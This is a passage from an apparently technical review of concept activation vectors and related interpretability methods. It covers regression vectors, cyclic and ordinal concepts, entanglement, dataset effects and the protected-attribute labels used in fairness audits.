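*f*(*d*) = 1.967 *e*<sup>−1.235*d*</sup>

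where *d* is the number of steps between two words in the tree and *f* measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Each extra step reduces the excess by about 70%.

Word2vec, an older method for making word embeddings, derives its vectors from such co-occurrence statistics. Nava and Wyart prove that if the statistics depend only on distance in a regular tree and fall as that distance grows, the main directions of variation follow the tree from coarse to fine. In the organism example, the first direction is roughly the same for every word. The second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Birds and fish are equally far from every plant, so their effects on a plant word cancel, and plant words have a value of zero along the direction that separates birds from fish. Finer distinctions are therefore at right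 angles to broader ones, without any requirement about how the model should use them.

They checked this on many 15-word trees from WordNet. In both word2vec embeddings and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors, the main directions matched the prediction much better than with shuffled words. Nava and Wyart then built artificial vectors from the fitted curve alone and repeated Park and colleagues' test with the 70% samples. The differences between child and parent were again nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular to the parent.

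This weakens both sides of the dispute. The pattern reflects how people use words, so high dimensions and whitening don't fully explain it. But the same pattern appears in vectors built only from word counts, so it doesn't show that a language model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. The proof covers word2vec but leaves out words with several meanings, and extending it to how language models learn remains an open problem.

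The theory also has two limits for anyone building CAVs. Park and colleagues' whitening works only at the last layer, and they leave open the geometry of earlier layers, where researchers usually fit CAVs. Their method also needs concepts whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tries to get around both limits by learning a linear map from a narrower concept's activation at one layer to the broader concept's activation at a later one, so that it can handle members with multi-token names, such as Babe Ruth for "baseball player".

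## Concepts measured on a scale, and concepts that one direction cannot hold

Ages, incomes and the sizes of cell nuclei have a natural order, unlike religious groups. Fitting a CAV to yes-or-no labels discards the measured value of such a concept. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) replaces the classifier with a regression, which predicts a measured value instead of a group.

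### Regression concept vectors

The tester collects inputs with a known measurement *c*, such as a person's age, and records their activations *a* at one layer. There is no negative set. Least squares then finds the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

Σ (*c* − (*w* · *a* + *b*))²

The predicted value *w* · *a* + *b* rises fastest in the direction of *w*, as a linear classifier's score does. This direction is the regression concept vector, and the tester calculates sensitivities along it as with any CAV.

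Suppose the fitted formula for age is 3*a*<sub>1</sub> + 4*a*<sub>2</sub> + 10. A step of length one along (0.6, 0.8) raises the predicted age by 5 years. If the gradient of a lender's logit is (2, −1), the logit rises at a rate of 0.4 along the same direction, or 0.08 per year of age. A vector fitted to the labels "young" and "old" can't give a rate per year of age.

Least squares predicts the concept from the activation, so like a classifier it may use some of its weights only to cancel noise. The covariance formula behind Pattern-CAVs avoids this, and it works with measured values as well as zeros and ones. When a layer has more numbers than the tester has examples, least squares can usually fit any measurements exactly, even random ones, so the tester should check the fit on examples held back from training.

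To summarise the sensitivities of many inputs, Graziani and colleagues propose the score

Br = *R*² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

*R*² is the share of the variation in the measurements that the regression accounts for, so a vector that follows the concept poorly gets a lower score. The ratio keeps the sign of the effect and lowers the score when sensitivities vary so much between inputs that their average poorly represents any one of them. After computing Br for several concepts, the researchers divide every score by the largest absolute value, so the strongest concept tested always gets 1 or −1.

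Graziani and colleagues object that the TCAV score ignores the size of the sensitivities. Br takes size into account only in part, because it measures how consistent an effect is rather than how large. If every sensitivity were ten times as large, the mean and the standard deviation would both grow tenfold and Br would stay the same.

### Nuclei in breast tissue

The founding study examined a ResNet-101 that labels small patches of microscope images as tumour or non-tumour with 92% accuracy. Pathologists grade breast cancer partly by the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei. Graziani and colleagues took 300 patches of breast tissue from another dataset, in which annotators had outlined the nuclei, and computed six average measurements for each patch. They then calculated sensitivities on 300 patches from the tumour data.

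Three of the six measurements, including contrast and correlation, describe texture. Contrast is high when neighbouring pixels differ in brightness, and correlation is high when a pixel's brightness is predictable from its neighbours'. Contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so a rise in contrast usually pushed the output towards "tumour". Correlation had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, the strongest of the six, so a rise in correlation pushed the output towards "non-tumour".

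Br ruled out the Euler coefficient, a measure of shape, but TCAV did not. The coefficient's *R*² varied greatly between runs, which suggests that its vectors were close to random directions. Over 30 repetitions, its TCAV scores still differed significantly from 0.5 by the study's threshold (p = 0.01). For Br, the p-value was 1.0.

The results for texture agree with pathologists' use of unusually dark nuclei as a warning sign, but nobody knew the correct scores in advance. Contrast also had a correlation of 0.41 with the network's predictions before the researchers fitted any vector, so a direction that predicts contrast would tend to align with the tumour output even if the network does not use contrast.

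### Cutting a scale into groups

Many audits still turn a scale into a yes-or-no label. In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) examined systems that grade spoken English. They divided speakers into those aged 30 or under and those over 30, and the resulting vectors were almost perpendicular to the gradient of the predicted grade. This result is weak evidence about whether the systems treat a 40-year-old and a 70-year-old differently, because both have the same label.

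The choice of cut can also change the vector. Labroo and colleagues cut the European scale of language levels, which runs from A1 to C2, at three places. In the last hidden layer of a transcript-based grader, the average cosine similarity between the vector and the gradient was 0.54 for "at least A2", 0.37 for "at least B1" and 0.24 for "at least B2". The A2 cut contrasts 1,579 speakers with the 78 weakest, while the B2 cut divides the speakers almost in half. An auditor who tried only one cut could reach quite different conclusions about how strongly proficiency affects the grade, depending on which cut it was.

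Suppose, for example, that people aged 20, 40, 60 and 80 are equally common, and their average activations are (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) and (2, 4). As age increases, the average activation moves right, then up. The table gives the difference of means for "old" at three age cutoffs. It also gives the sensitivity along each of these vectors, scaled to length one, when the gradient is (1, −0.5).

| "Old" means over | Difference of means | Sensitivity |
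|---|---|---|
| 30 | (2, 2) | 0.35 |
| 50 | (1, 3) | −0.16 |
| 70 | (0.67, 3.33) | −0.29 |

If the gradient is the same for everyone, the TCAV score is 1 with the first age threshold and 0 with the other two, so the concept being tested depends on the threshold. If the activation moved in a straight line with age, all three thresholds would give the same direction, and only the age differences within each group would be lost.

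Ordered grades fall between categories and measurements. The Fitzpatrick scale, for example, sorts skin into six ordered types by how it reacts to sunlight. A regression on the type numbers treats the steps between types as equal, but the step from type 3 to type 4 may not be the same size as the step from type 1 to type 2.

Suppose three equally common grades have average activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 3). If the tester codes them 1, 2 and 3, the covariance formula gives the direction (1, 3), which is the highest grade's average minus the lowest's. The middle grade's average has no influence. The codes 1, 2 and 6 give the direction (1, 4.5), and 1, 5 and 6 give (1, 2), although all three codings keep the grades in order. It is safer to start by fitting a vector to each pair of neighbouring grades. Here those vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 3), which are at right angles, so no single vector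 describes both changes.

Another option is to treat each grade as its own concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) did this for the five grades of prostate cancer, using a network that predicts whether a patient will die of the disease. Separate classifiers recognised the grades with 90% to 100% accuracy. This method assumes nothing about the spacing between grades, but it ignores their order. The high accuracy is less surprising because the network's inputs included the two scores from which doctors calculate the grade.

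### An effect that changes direction

Keeping the full scale doesn't help if the summary of the sensitivities hides the effect. Suppose a lender's model favours people near 40, with the logit

−(age − 40)² / 100

and suppose the activation is simply the person's age. The CAV points towards higher ages, and the sensitivity is the slope of the logit.

| Age | Logit | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −4 | 0.4 |
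| 30 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 50 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 60 | −4 | −0.4 |

Half of the sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5, the value for no effect. Their mean is 0, so Br is also 0, even though the regression fits perfectly. Yet the output depends on age for all four applicants. If the lender approves everyone with a logit above −2, it accepts the applicants aged 30 and 50 and rejects the other two. Comparing approval rates for people under and over 40 would also miss this dependence, because both rates are 50%.

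Plotting each person's sensitivity against age shows the pattern. An auditor who needs a single number can average the absolute sensitivities, which gives 0.3 here. Absolute values never cancel, so random vectors also give a positive average, and the auditor has to compare the 0.3 with the averages from random vectors.

### Concept activation regions

In the lender's model, one direction represented age correctly and only the summary failed. Sometimes no direction can represent the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of a network that separates tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose their activations are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Straight boundaries can separate the four animals, but the striped ones are at opposite corners. The striped animals and the others both average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero.

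A concept activation region replaces the direction with a part of activation space, which may consist of several separate pieces. It relies on a kernel, a function *κ* that is large when two activations are close together. The density of the concept at a point *a* is

*ρ*(*a*) = average of *κ*(*a*, *p*) over the concept set − average of *κ*(*a*, *q*) over the negative set

and the region is roughly where *ρ* is positive. With *κ* = exp(−distance²/2), the density is about 0.37 at the tiger and the zebra and −0.37 at the lion and the cow. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit an SVM with such a kernel, which needs only some of the examples to define the boundary. On handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds, it recognised concepts in unseen examples substantially better than a linear classifier did, especially in later layers.

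The corresponding score, TCAR, is the share of a class's inputs whose activations lie inside the region. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared it with the share of each class that shows the concept according to human labels. TCAR's correlations with that share were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 on the three datasets, and TCAV's were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52.

That comparison favours TCAR, because TCAV does not try to measure how common a concept is. TCAR uses no gradient, so it measures how often the model encodes the concept within a class, not whether the output depends on it. If 30% of approved applicants are women, a perfect region for "female" gives a TCAR score of 0.3 whether or not the lender's model uses sex. The region also doesn't provide a single vector for steering or erasure, and a concept measured on a scale still needs a cut-off. Wenkmann and Garreau later found that the variability of regions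 falls roughly as 1/*N*, as it does for vectors, but computing time grows as *N*² rather than *N*.

### Concept gradients

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the gradient but let the direction vary from input to input. They treat a concept as a function *g* that gives its value for any input, such as the perimeter of a cell. In practice they copy the model under study and train some of its layers further until the copy predicts the concept. For a single concept, the concept gradient is

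CG = (∇*g* · ∇*h*) / |∇*g*|²

where ∇*h* is the gradient of the model's output and ∇*g* that of the concept, both with respect to the same activation. The result is the change in output per unit of the concept. If *g* is linear, ∇*g* is a fixed vector and the formula gives an ordinary sensitivity in the concept's own units. For the formula 3*a*<sub>1</sub> + 4*a*<sub>2</sub> + 10 it gives 2/25, the same 0.08 per year as before.

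Many changes to an activation would raise the concept by one unit. The formula uses the shortest, but real changes may be different. In the earlier example where *a*<sub>1</sub> = *c* + *n* and *a*<sub>2</sub> = *n*, a perfect concept model is *g* = *a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub>. When the logit's gradient is (0, −1), the concept gradient is 0.5, although adding stripes would not change the logit. Using a non-linear *g* therefore doesn't solve the problem that noise causes for classifiers.

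When concepts are related, their concept gradients depend on whether they are computed separately or together. Suppose the output is *x*<sub>0</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>, one concept is *x*<sub>0</sub> and another is *x*<sub>0</sub> + 0.1*x*<sub>1</sub>. Computed separately, their gradients are 1 and about 1.09. If they are computed together, so that each describes a change with the other concept held fixed, they are −9 and 10. Bai and colleagues recommend the separate version because it agreed better with human labels, but both are valid under different assumptions about what else may change.

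In a toy model with a known answer, the concept gradient's mean squared error was 0.0036, compared with 0.035 for the best CAV. Part of this gap may come from a difference in units, since a CAV's sensitivity is not a rate per unit of the concept. For photographs of birds, Bai and colleagues ranked 112 attributes by importance and measured what share of the attributes present ranked in the top 30. The share was 98% for concept gradients on each of three networks, and 61% to 73% for TCAV. The lead reported in the paper's introduction is only 6% when each method uses its best layer, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Like the test of TCAR, this test measures whether a method finds attributes that are present, which the network may not use. Concept gradients also require a second trained network and a choice of layer.

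Recent evidence suggests that directions vary between inputs. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put about 1,000 words into prompts that stressed, for example, their sensory properties or emotional associations. They measured how far each word's activation moved from its position in a neutral prompt. Across 23 language models, the leading direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance in these movements. A typical word moved at an angle of 38 to 50 degrees to the average direction, and abstract words deviated more than concrete ones. Random movements in so many dimensions would be at about 90 degrees, so one shared vector is a usable approximation, but it loses a good deal of the variation between words. Hu and colleagues changed the prompt around a word, not the amount of a concept such as age, so the finding may not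 apply to concepts measured on a scale.

### Circles and curves

Some ordered concepts, such as the days of the week, are cyclic. If a tester numbers the days from Monday (1) to Sunday (7), Sunday and Monday are as far apart as possible, even though they are consecutive. If a model arranges the days evenly around a circle, the best linear regression predicts 5.8 for Friday, 6.2 for Saturday and 5.0 for Sunday, with an *R*² of 0.66, although the model's representation is perfect.

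Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They fit two numbers instead of one, so that day *d* has the target

(cos(2π*d*/7), sin(2π*d*/7))

A plane can hold two separate features instead of one. Engels and colleagues count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, like dog-breed labels. On a circle, knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other, so the coordinates aren't independent.

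The researchers then tested whether models use the circle. They asked the models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They then replaced the activation's circular coordinates with those of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a circle can exist in a model that can't do the task.

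A circular representation puts Sunday next to Monday, but the tester must guess the shape or search for it. "One day later" is also a different direction at every point on the circle, so there is no single vector to test. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and don't know whether the models have few of them or their search missed some.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circles to how often words appear together in text. For two months, this depends mainly on the time between them. The researchers prove that word embeddings trained on such statistics vary as sine and cosine waves along each main direction. The slow waves make the circle, and faster, smaller ones add ripples. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof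 to other symmetries, including those of musical chords, and recovers the circle of fifths.

Years don't wrap around, so they form an open, rippled curve. A linear probe can still predict the year from this curve, because a weighted sum of enough waves comes close to a straight line. For a regression concept vector, a high *R*² therefore shows that some direction predicts the year, but the activation may move in a different direction from each year to the next.

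A smooth curve also suggests that the points between its examples have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this, since "very late on Monday" moved Monday's activation towards Tuesday's. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B with clock times. These shifted the activation by at most 6 degrees, similar to the effect of phrases about the weather, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by about a minute. An equally large step off the circle, in the direction that separates early from late, changed it by one to two hours.

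Gupta and colleagues also moved an early layer's activation around the circle at a steady speed. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, which suggests seven separate states rather than a continuous ring. They add that researchers don't fully understand why activations have such stable zones. They also cite Feucht and colleagues, who found that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to calculate.

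Weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. Age could turn out differently, but an auditor would need to run the same tests on a curve drawn through the average activations for people aged 20, 40 and 60 before treating the points in between as ages 30 and 50.

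## What else a concept vector responds to

A CAV takes its name from its examples, whether their labels are categories or measurements. If a tester fits a CAV to pictures of red triangles and calls it "red", the vector will probably respond to triangles too. The vector can also depend on the layer, where the concept appears in the picture, and the dataset the examples came from.

### Entanglement

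*Explaining Explainability* calls a vector entangled if it also responds to a second concept. Formally, the vector *v*<sub>1</sub> for one concept is entangled with a second concept if

*a*<sup>+</sup> · *v*<sub>1</sub> > *a*<sup>−</sup> · *v*<sub>1</sub>

for every activation *a*<sup>+</sup> from pictures that show the second concept and every *a*<sup>−</sup> from that concept's negative set. This is a strict condition. Many vectors fail it even for their own concept, since the classifiers behind them are typically 80% to 95% accurate.

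In practice, researchers look at the cosine similarity of the two vectors. If the second concept's vector is a difference of means and the similarity is positive, pictures with that concept score higher along *v*<sub>1</sub> on average.

To study entanglement where the right answer is known, the researchers created Elements, a dataset of computer-generated images. Each image contains four shapes that vary in colour, shape and texture, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". The researchers trained networks on three versions of the dataset:

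- With every combination equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity.
- When only triangles could be red, although they could also be green or blue, the similarity became slightly positive.
- When all triangles were red and nothing else was, the two vectors were almost as similar as repeated fits of a single concept. Both concept sets then contained only red triangles, so no fitting method could have told the two ideas apart.

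For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in the first network. In the second, "red" also had a high score.

This can happen in a simplified layer with two activations, the share of an image's shapes that are triangles and the share that are red. In the second dataset, images with only red shapes contain only triangles, so the average activation of the "red" set is (1, 1). If the 27 permitted combinations are equally common, random images average (1/3, 1/9). Scaling the difference of means, (2/3, 8/9), to length one gives the concept vector (0.6, 0.8). If the logit depends on triangles but not on red, with gradient (1, 0), every image has a sensitivity of 0.6 to "red" and the TCAV score is 1. In the first dataset, a quarter of the shapes are triangles in both the "red" and random sets, so the vector is (0, 1) and the sensitivity is 0.

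The second network's test results also suggest that the high score doesn't mean the network uses "red". Of 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network classified all of them correctly. The triangles came in three colours, so the network evidently didn't need red to recognise the class. *Explaining Explainability* attributes the high score to the association between the two vectors.

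The lack of errors doesn't quite prove this, because every red striped shape in that dataset is a triangle, so a network could use red as extra evidence for the class without making a mistake. Images of red striped squares would test for that, but the dataset excludes them.

Colour vectors oppose one another, so "red" also means "not blue", which can mislead in a similar way. A class whose logit falls when blue is present can have a positive score for "red", even if red itself has no effect. The opposition was weaker in a version of Elements with six colours instead of three. This fits the geometry of group offsets, whose cosine similarity is −1/(*k* − 1) for *k* equally spaced groups, or −0.5 for three and −0.2 for six.

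### Beards and neckties

Photographs of people contain such associations without anyone designing them. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) studied CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. They computed concept vectors as differences of means, and the vectors formed two groups, one for attributes associated with men and one for attributes associated with women. "Beard" and "necktie" pointed in similar directions because both are common in pictures of men. When they moved an image generator's activations along the "necktie" vector, the people in the pictures gained moustaches and glasses as well as neckties.

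To fix this, they fit all the vectors together, with a penalty that grows as the angles between them move away from 90 degrees. This made the vectors nearly perpendicular and on average only slightly worse at detecting their own concepts, although the vector for "young" declined more than the others. Too large a penalty made detection much worse. With the new vector, the generator added neckties with fewer side effects.

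Making the new vectors perpendicular doesn't guarantee that each responds to only one concept. Suppose "necktie" starts as (1, 0) and "beard" as (0.8, 0.6), and the penalty turns both by the same angle, away from each other, until they are perpendicular. The new "necktie" vector is about (0.89, −0.45). Its cosine similarity with the original "beard" vector has fallen from 0.8 but is still 0.45, so pictures with beards would still score higher along it on average.

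### Different layers

Suppose *f* is the part of a network that turns the activation at one layer into the activation at a later one. *Explaining Explainability* calls vectors *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> in these layers consistent if

*f*(*a* + *v*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*(*a*) + *v*<sub>2</sub>

for every activation *a*. The researchers prove that, for a smooth *f*, this requires *f* to be a linear function plus a periodic one that repeats with every step of *v*<sub>1</sub>. A purely linear *f* qualifies, but neural networks contain non-linear steps. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If *v*<sub>1</sub> adds 2, an activation of 3 becomes 5 and the output also rises by 2. An activation of −1 becomes 1, but the output rises only from 0 to 1. No single *v*<sub>2</sub> matches both changes.

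TCAV scores can still agree between layers, because they depend only on the signs of the sensitivities. To measure how often they do, the researchers calculate

consistency = |2*p* − 1|

where *p* is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the average for random vectors. The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The second figure covers eight layers, for which coin tosses would average 0.27. Agreement was therefore usual, but 23% of the concept–class pairs in Elements and 14% of those in ImageNet scored 0.5 or less. With eight layers, a score of 0.5 means that two of them disagree with the other six.

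Some disagreements between layers would change a tester's conclusion. In Elements, "cross" had a positive effect on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative effect at the next, although the classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate at both. In the ResNet-50, "striped" had a positive effect on "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but no clear effect at earlier ones.

One likely reason is that the vectors represent different versions of the concept. When the researchers generated images to match the "car" vector as closely as possible, the images for early layers showed box-like shapes, and those for later layers showed recognisable parts of cars. A test at an early layer may therefore measure sensitivity to box-like shapes.

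He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, treat the disagreement between layers as a fault to correct. They report that irrelevant concepts such as "dotted" can score high for "zebra" at some layers. Their method compresses the vectors from several layers to a common size, combines them into one, and converts the result back into a vector for each layer. Training penalises differences between the layers' TCAV scores, so the lower variance they report is partly a result of that penalty. Lower variance doesn't show that the scores are correct, and if the early "car" vector represents boxes rather than cars, combining it with the others hides a useful finding.

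### Location in the picture

Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, keep their activations in a grid that roughly matches the layout of the picture. A CAV for such a layer has a list of entries for each grid position, and the length of that list is the position's spatial norm:

norm at position (*i*, *j*) = √(*v*<sub>ij1</sub>² + *v*<sub>ij2</sub>² + … + *v*<sub>ijD</sub>²)

where *D* is the number of entries per position. In the last block of ResNet-50, the 100,352 entries reduce to a 7-by-7 map of norms. Where the norm is near zero, that part of the picture's activation contributes almost nothing to the sensitivity.

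In *Explaining Explainability*, concept sets with stripes only on the left produced vectors with high norms on the left. The researchers used such vectors to test a network whose classes depended on location. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vector for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores of the vector for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors.

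A vector can also depend on location without the tester intending it. In the melanoma study, the earlier layers' vectors for dark borders around a photograph had high norms mainly at the top. The researchers suspected the example pictures were lopsided, so they flipped them at random. The classifiers became more accurate, but the norms became only slightly more even, so part of the imbalance seems to come from the network.

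Even when the concept can appear anywhere, a single vector's norms vary by position because the negative examples are random. Averaging the norms over many runs removes this variation, so a uniform average map doesn't mean that each vector's norms are uniform. The map also shows only where a vector has large entries, not whether moving along them raises or lowers the logit, which depends on the gradient.

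### The collection behind the examples

The same concept can get different vectors when the examples come from different datasets. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene-recognition network, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal, two public datasets with labelled objects. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1.

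The vectors still detected their concepts well. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random picture with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. The vectors averaged 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing detection alone would not have revealed that the two directions were almost perpendicular. Some of the difference in direction probably comes from sampling, since Wenkmann and Garreau found that even vectors from a single collection vary between runs.

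The researchers also explained the network's output with a simpler method, which predicts that output from the objects labelled in each picture. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. "Dog" was important for "corn field" only with Pascal, where 12% of pictures contain a dog, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k. The network was the same throughout, so these differences came from the pictures and their labels.

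### What "female" can pick up

Photographs of women show much besides the sex of the people in them. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured this by hiding parts of the pictures in COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. For each kind of alteration, they trained a new classifier to predict whether a picture was labelled "female" or "male". They took these labels from the pictures' captions, so the labels reflect how people looked to the caption writers.

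| What the classifier could see | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| Person only, on a black background | 92.7% |
| White silhouette of the person | 74.8% |
| Background, with a rectangle hiding the person | 70.8% |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| Pose alone, centred and scaled to one size | 58.0% |
| Average colour of the picture | 58.0% |

A silhouette still shows clothing and hair length. Colour gives some information about gender because many of the men were on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appeared in close-up. People in the poses the classifier rated most "male" were smaller and more often in action, while those in the most "female" poses were larger and standing still.

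These classifiers show which cues accompany the label in the pictures, but not what any particular CAV responds to. A "female" vector fitted to such pictures can respond to any of these cues that the network encodes, and it may detect women accurately by relying on them.

Sorting other pictures by a concept vector can show what else it responds to. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" vector, the top three all showed women wearing neckties. An auditor could sort photographs of men by a "female" vector. If men with long hair came first, the vector would probably be responding to hair.

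### Leakage through concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem, because leakage can bring information about sex into the concept scores even when sex is not one of the listed concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and uses it to predict "male". Such leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

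Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, looked for gender leakage in a concept bottleneck model that recognises activities such as frying. Most of its concepts, which a language model had proposed, were objects or places with no connection to gender. The researchers trained a classifier to guess a person's gender from the predicted activity, and measured how much better it did than when guessing from the true activities, with enough random errors added to match the model's performance. This gap, called bias amplification, was 8.19 percentage points for the bottleneck model and 8.68 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck reduced it only slightly.

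Tong and colleagues then trained the bottleneck model to predict gender instead of activities. The concepts with the most weight included "necktie" and "blouse", but also "clay", "a mat" and "a goal". When they removed the 46 concepts that a language model rated most biased and retrained the activity model, fairness did not improve. They suspect the retrained model recovered the information from other concepts.

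Minor concept scores can affect the prediction. For one picture of frying, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction, and keeping only the top 25 changed it from "frying" to "cooking". Combining this kind of cut, which keeps only the highest concept scores for each picture, with training that makes the model's output reveal less about gender reduced amplification to 6.29 points, 28% less than in the ordinary network.

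*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* proposes measuring leakage by comparing a model's concept scores with the true concept labels. If the scores predict the answer better than the labels do, they must contain information beyond the labels. An auditor could likewise check whether the scores predict sex better than the labels do. The comparison can't detect information that the true labels already carry, such as the information about sex in the label "necktie".

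### Checks before using a vector

The table gives four checks that testers can run on a finished vector.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the vector with those for related concepts (*Explaining Explainability*) | Unexpected overlap, as between regular and irregular blood vessels in the melanoma study | Overlap with a concept for which the tester has no vector |
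| Repeat the test at several layers (*Explaining Explainability*) | A result that depends on the choice of layer | A cue that accompanies the concept at every layer |
| Map the spatial norms (*Explaining Explainability*) | A vector tied to one part of the picture | A different cue in the same place, such as hair around a face |
| Sort other pictures by the vector (Kim and colleagues) | A visible cue that the top pictures share | A cue that people overlook, such as average colour |

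Spatial norms also don't work for transformers, although *Explaining Explainability* found some evidence that vectors in an image transformer can depend on location too.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they are meant to explain. In their tests, "toilet" and "shower" were harder to learn than "bathroom", which casts doubt on the idea that the network recognises bathrooms by first recognising those objects. Even when a concept is easier to learn than the class, the network may not use it.

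The second is to take examples from data similar to the model's training data. This avoids testing the model on unfamiliar pictures, but it preserves the associations in the training data. A concept set for "red" drawn from the second Elements dataset can contain only triangles. Adding red squares would separate color from shape, but the network was not trained on any, so its activations for them may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

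The choice is usually less stark with photographs of people, because most large collections include the short-haired women and long-haired men that an auditor needs to separate "female" from "long hair". But the auditor can't realistically match the two sets on everything, since Meister and colleagues could predict the gender label from the background or from three average colour values.

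## Finding protected attributes in a model's activations

The review *Fairness in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a two-step audit of a model's internals. The auditor first checks whether the network has learned a protected attribute, for example by fitting a CAV, and then measures how much the attribute contributes to the output. Fitting a CAV requires labelled examples, and in text collections the labels usually record a pronoun, a way of writing or a reference to a group rather than who a person is.

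### What common datasets record

To build the BIOS dataset for *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies and extracted each subject's gender from pronouns such as "she" and "he". They call this gender "(likely) self-identified" because people usually write such biographies themselves, in the third person, or have someone who knows them do it, though the researchers couldn't be sure who wrote any particular one. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) uses the same data and treats the pronouns as a substitute for self-reported gender, since nobody asked the subjects.

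The TwitterAAE dataset records dialect. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, took 59.2 million tweets with location data and matched each to the racial makeup of the small census area it came from. They fitted a statistical model with separate word frequencies for each of four demographic categories. The model starts from the assumption that people write like their neighbours, but an author's words can override this. The African-American collection includes authors if the model attributed at least 80% of their words to that category. As *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) explains, a tweet can score high because of its words or because of where its author lives. Blodgett and colleagues stress that not all African Americans speak African-American English, and that not all of its speakers are African American.

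In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) recorded which identities online comments mentioned. The dataset is usually called Jigsaw, after the Google unit where they worked. Crowdworkers read 450,000 comments and answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" Any reference counted, including indirect ones such as "same-sex marriage". *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) describes the same labels as "disclosure" of personal identity, although a comment about Muslims may disclose nothing about its author.

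Two collections of hate speech use narrower rules, under which a friendly remark about women gets no "women" label. For the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), presented in *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) showed 44,671 posts to crowdworkers, who named the group a post targeted only if they judged the post potentially offensive. For ImplicitHate, presented in *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) had two annotators write down the target of each of 6,346 tweets that expressed hatred indirectly.

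### Membership, mention and style

Belonging to a group, mentioning it, and writing in a style associated with it are three different concepts, even if each is labeled "Black" in a dataset. Targeting a group is a special case of mentioning it. The table shows how these concepts apply to four imaginary tweets.

| Tweet | Author is Black | Mentions Black people | Targets Black people | In African-American English |
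|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Black lawyer complains about a late train in standard English | Yes | No | No | No |
| A White teenager who grew up with the dialect complains about the same train | No | No | No | Yes |
| A White historian praises Black soldiers | No | Yes | No | No |
| A White member of a hate group insults Black people | No | Yes | Yes | No |

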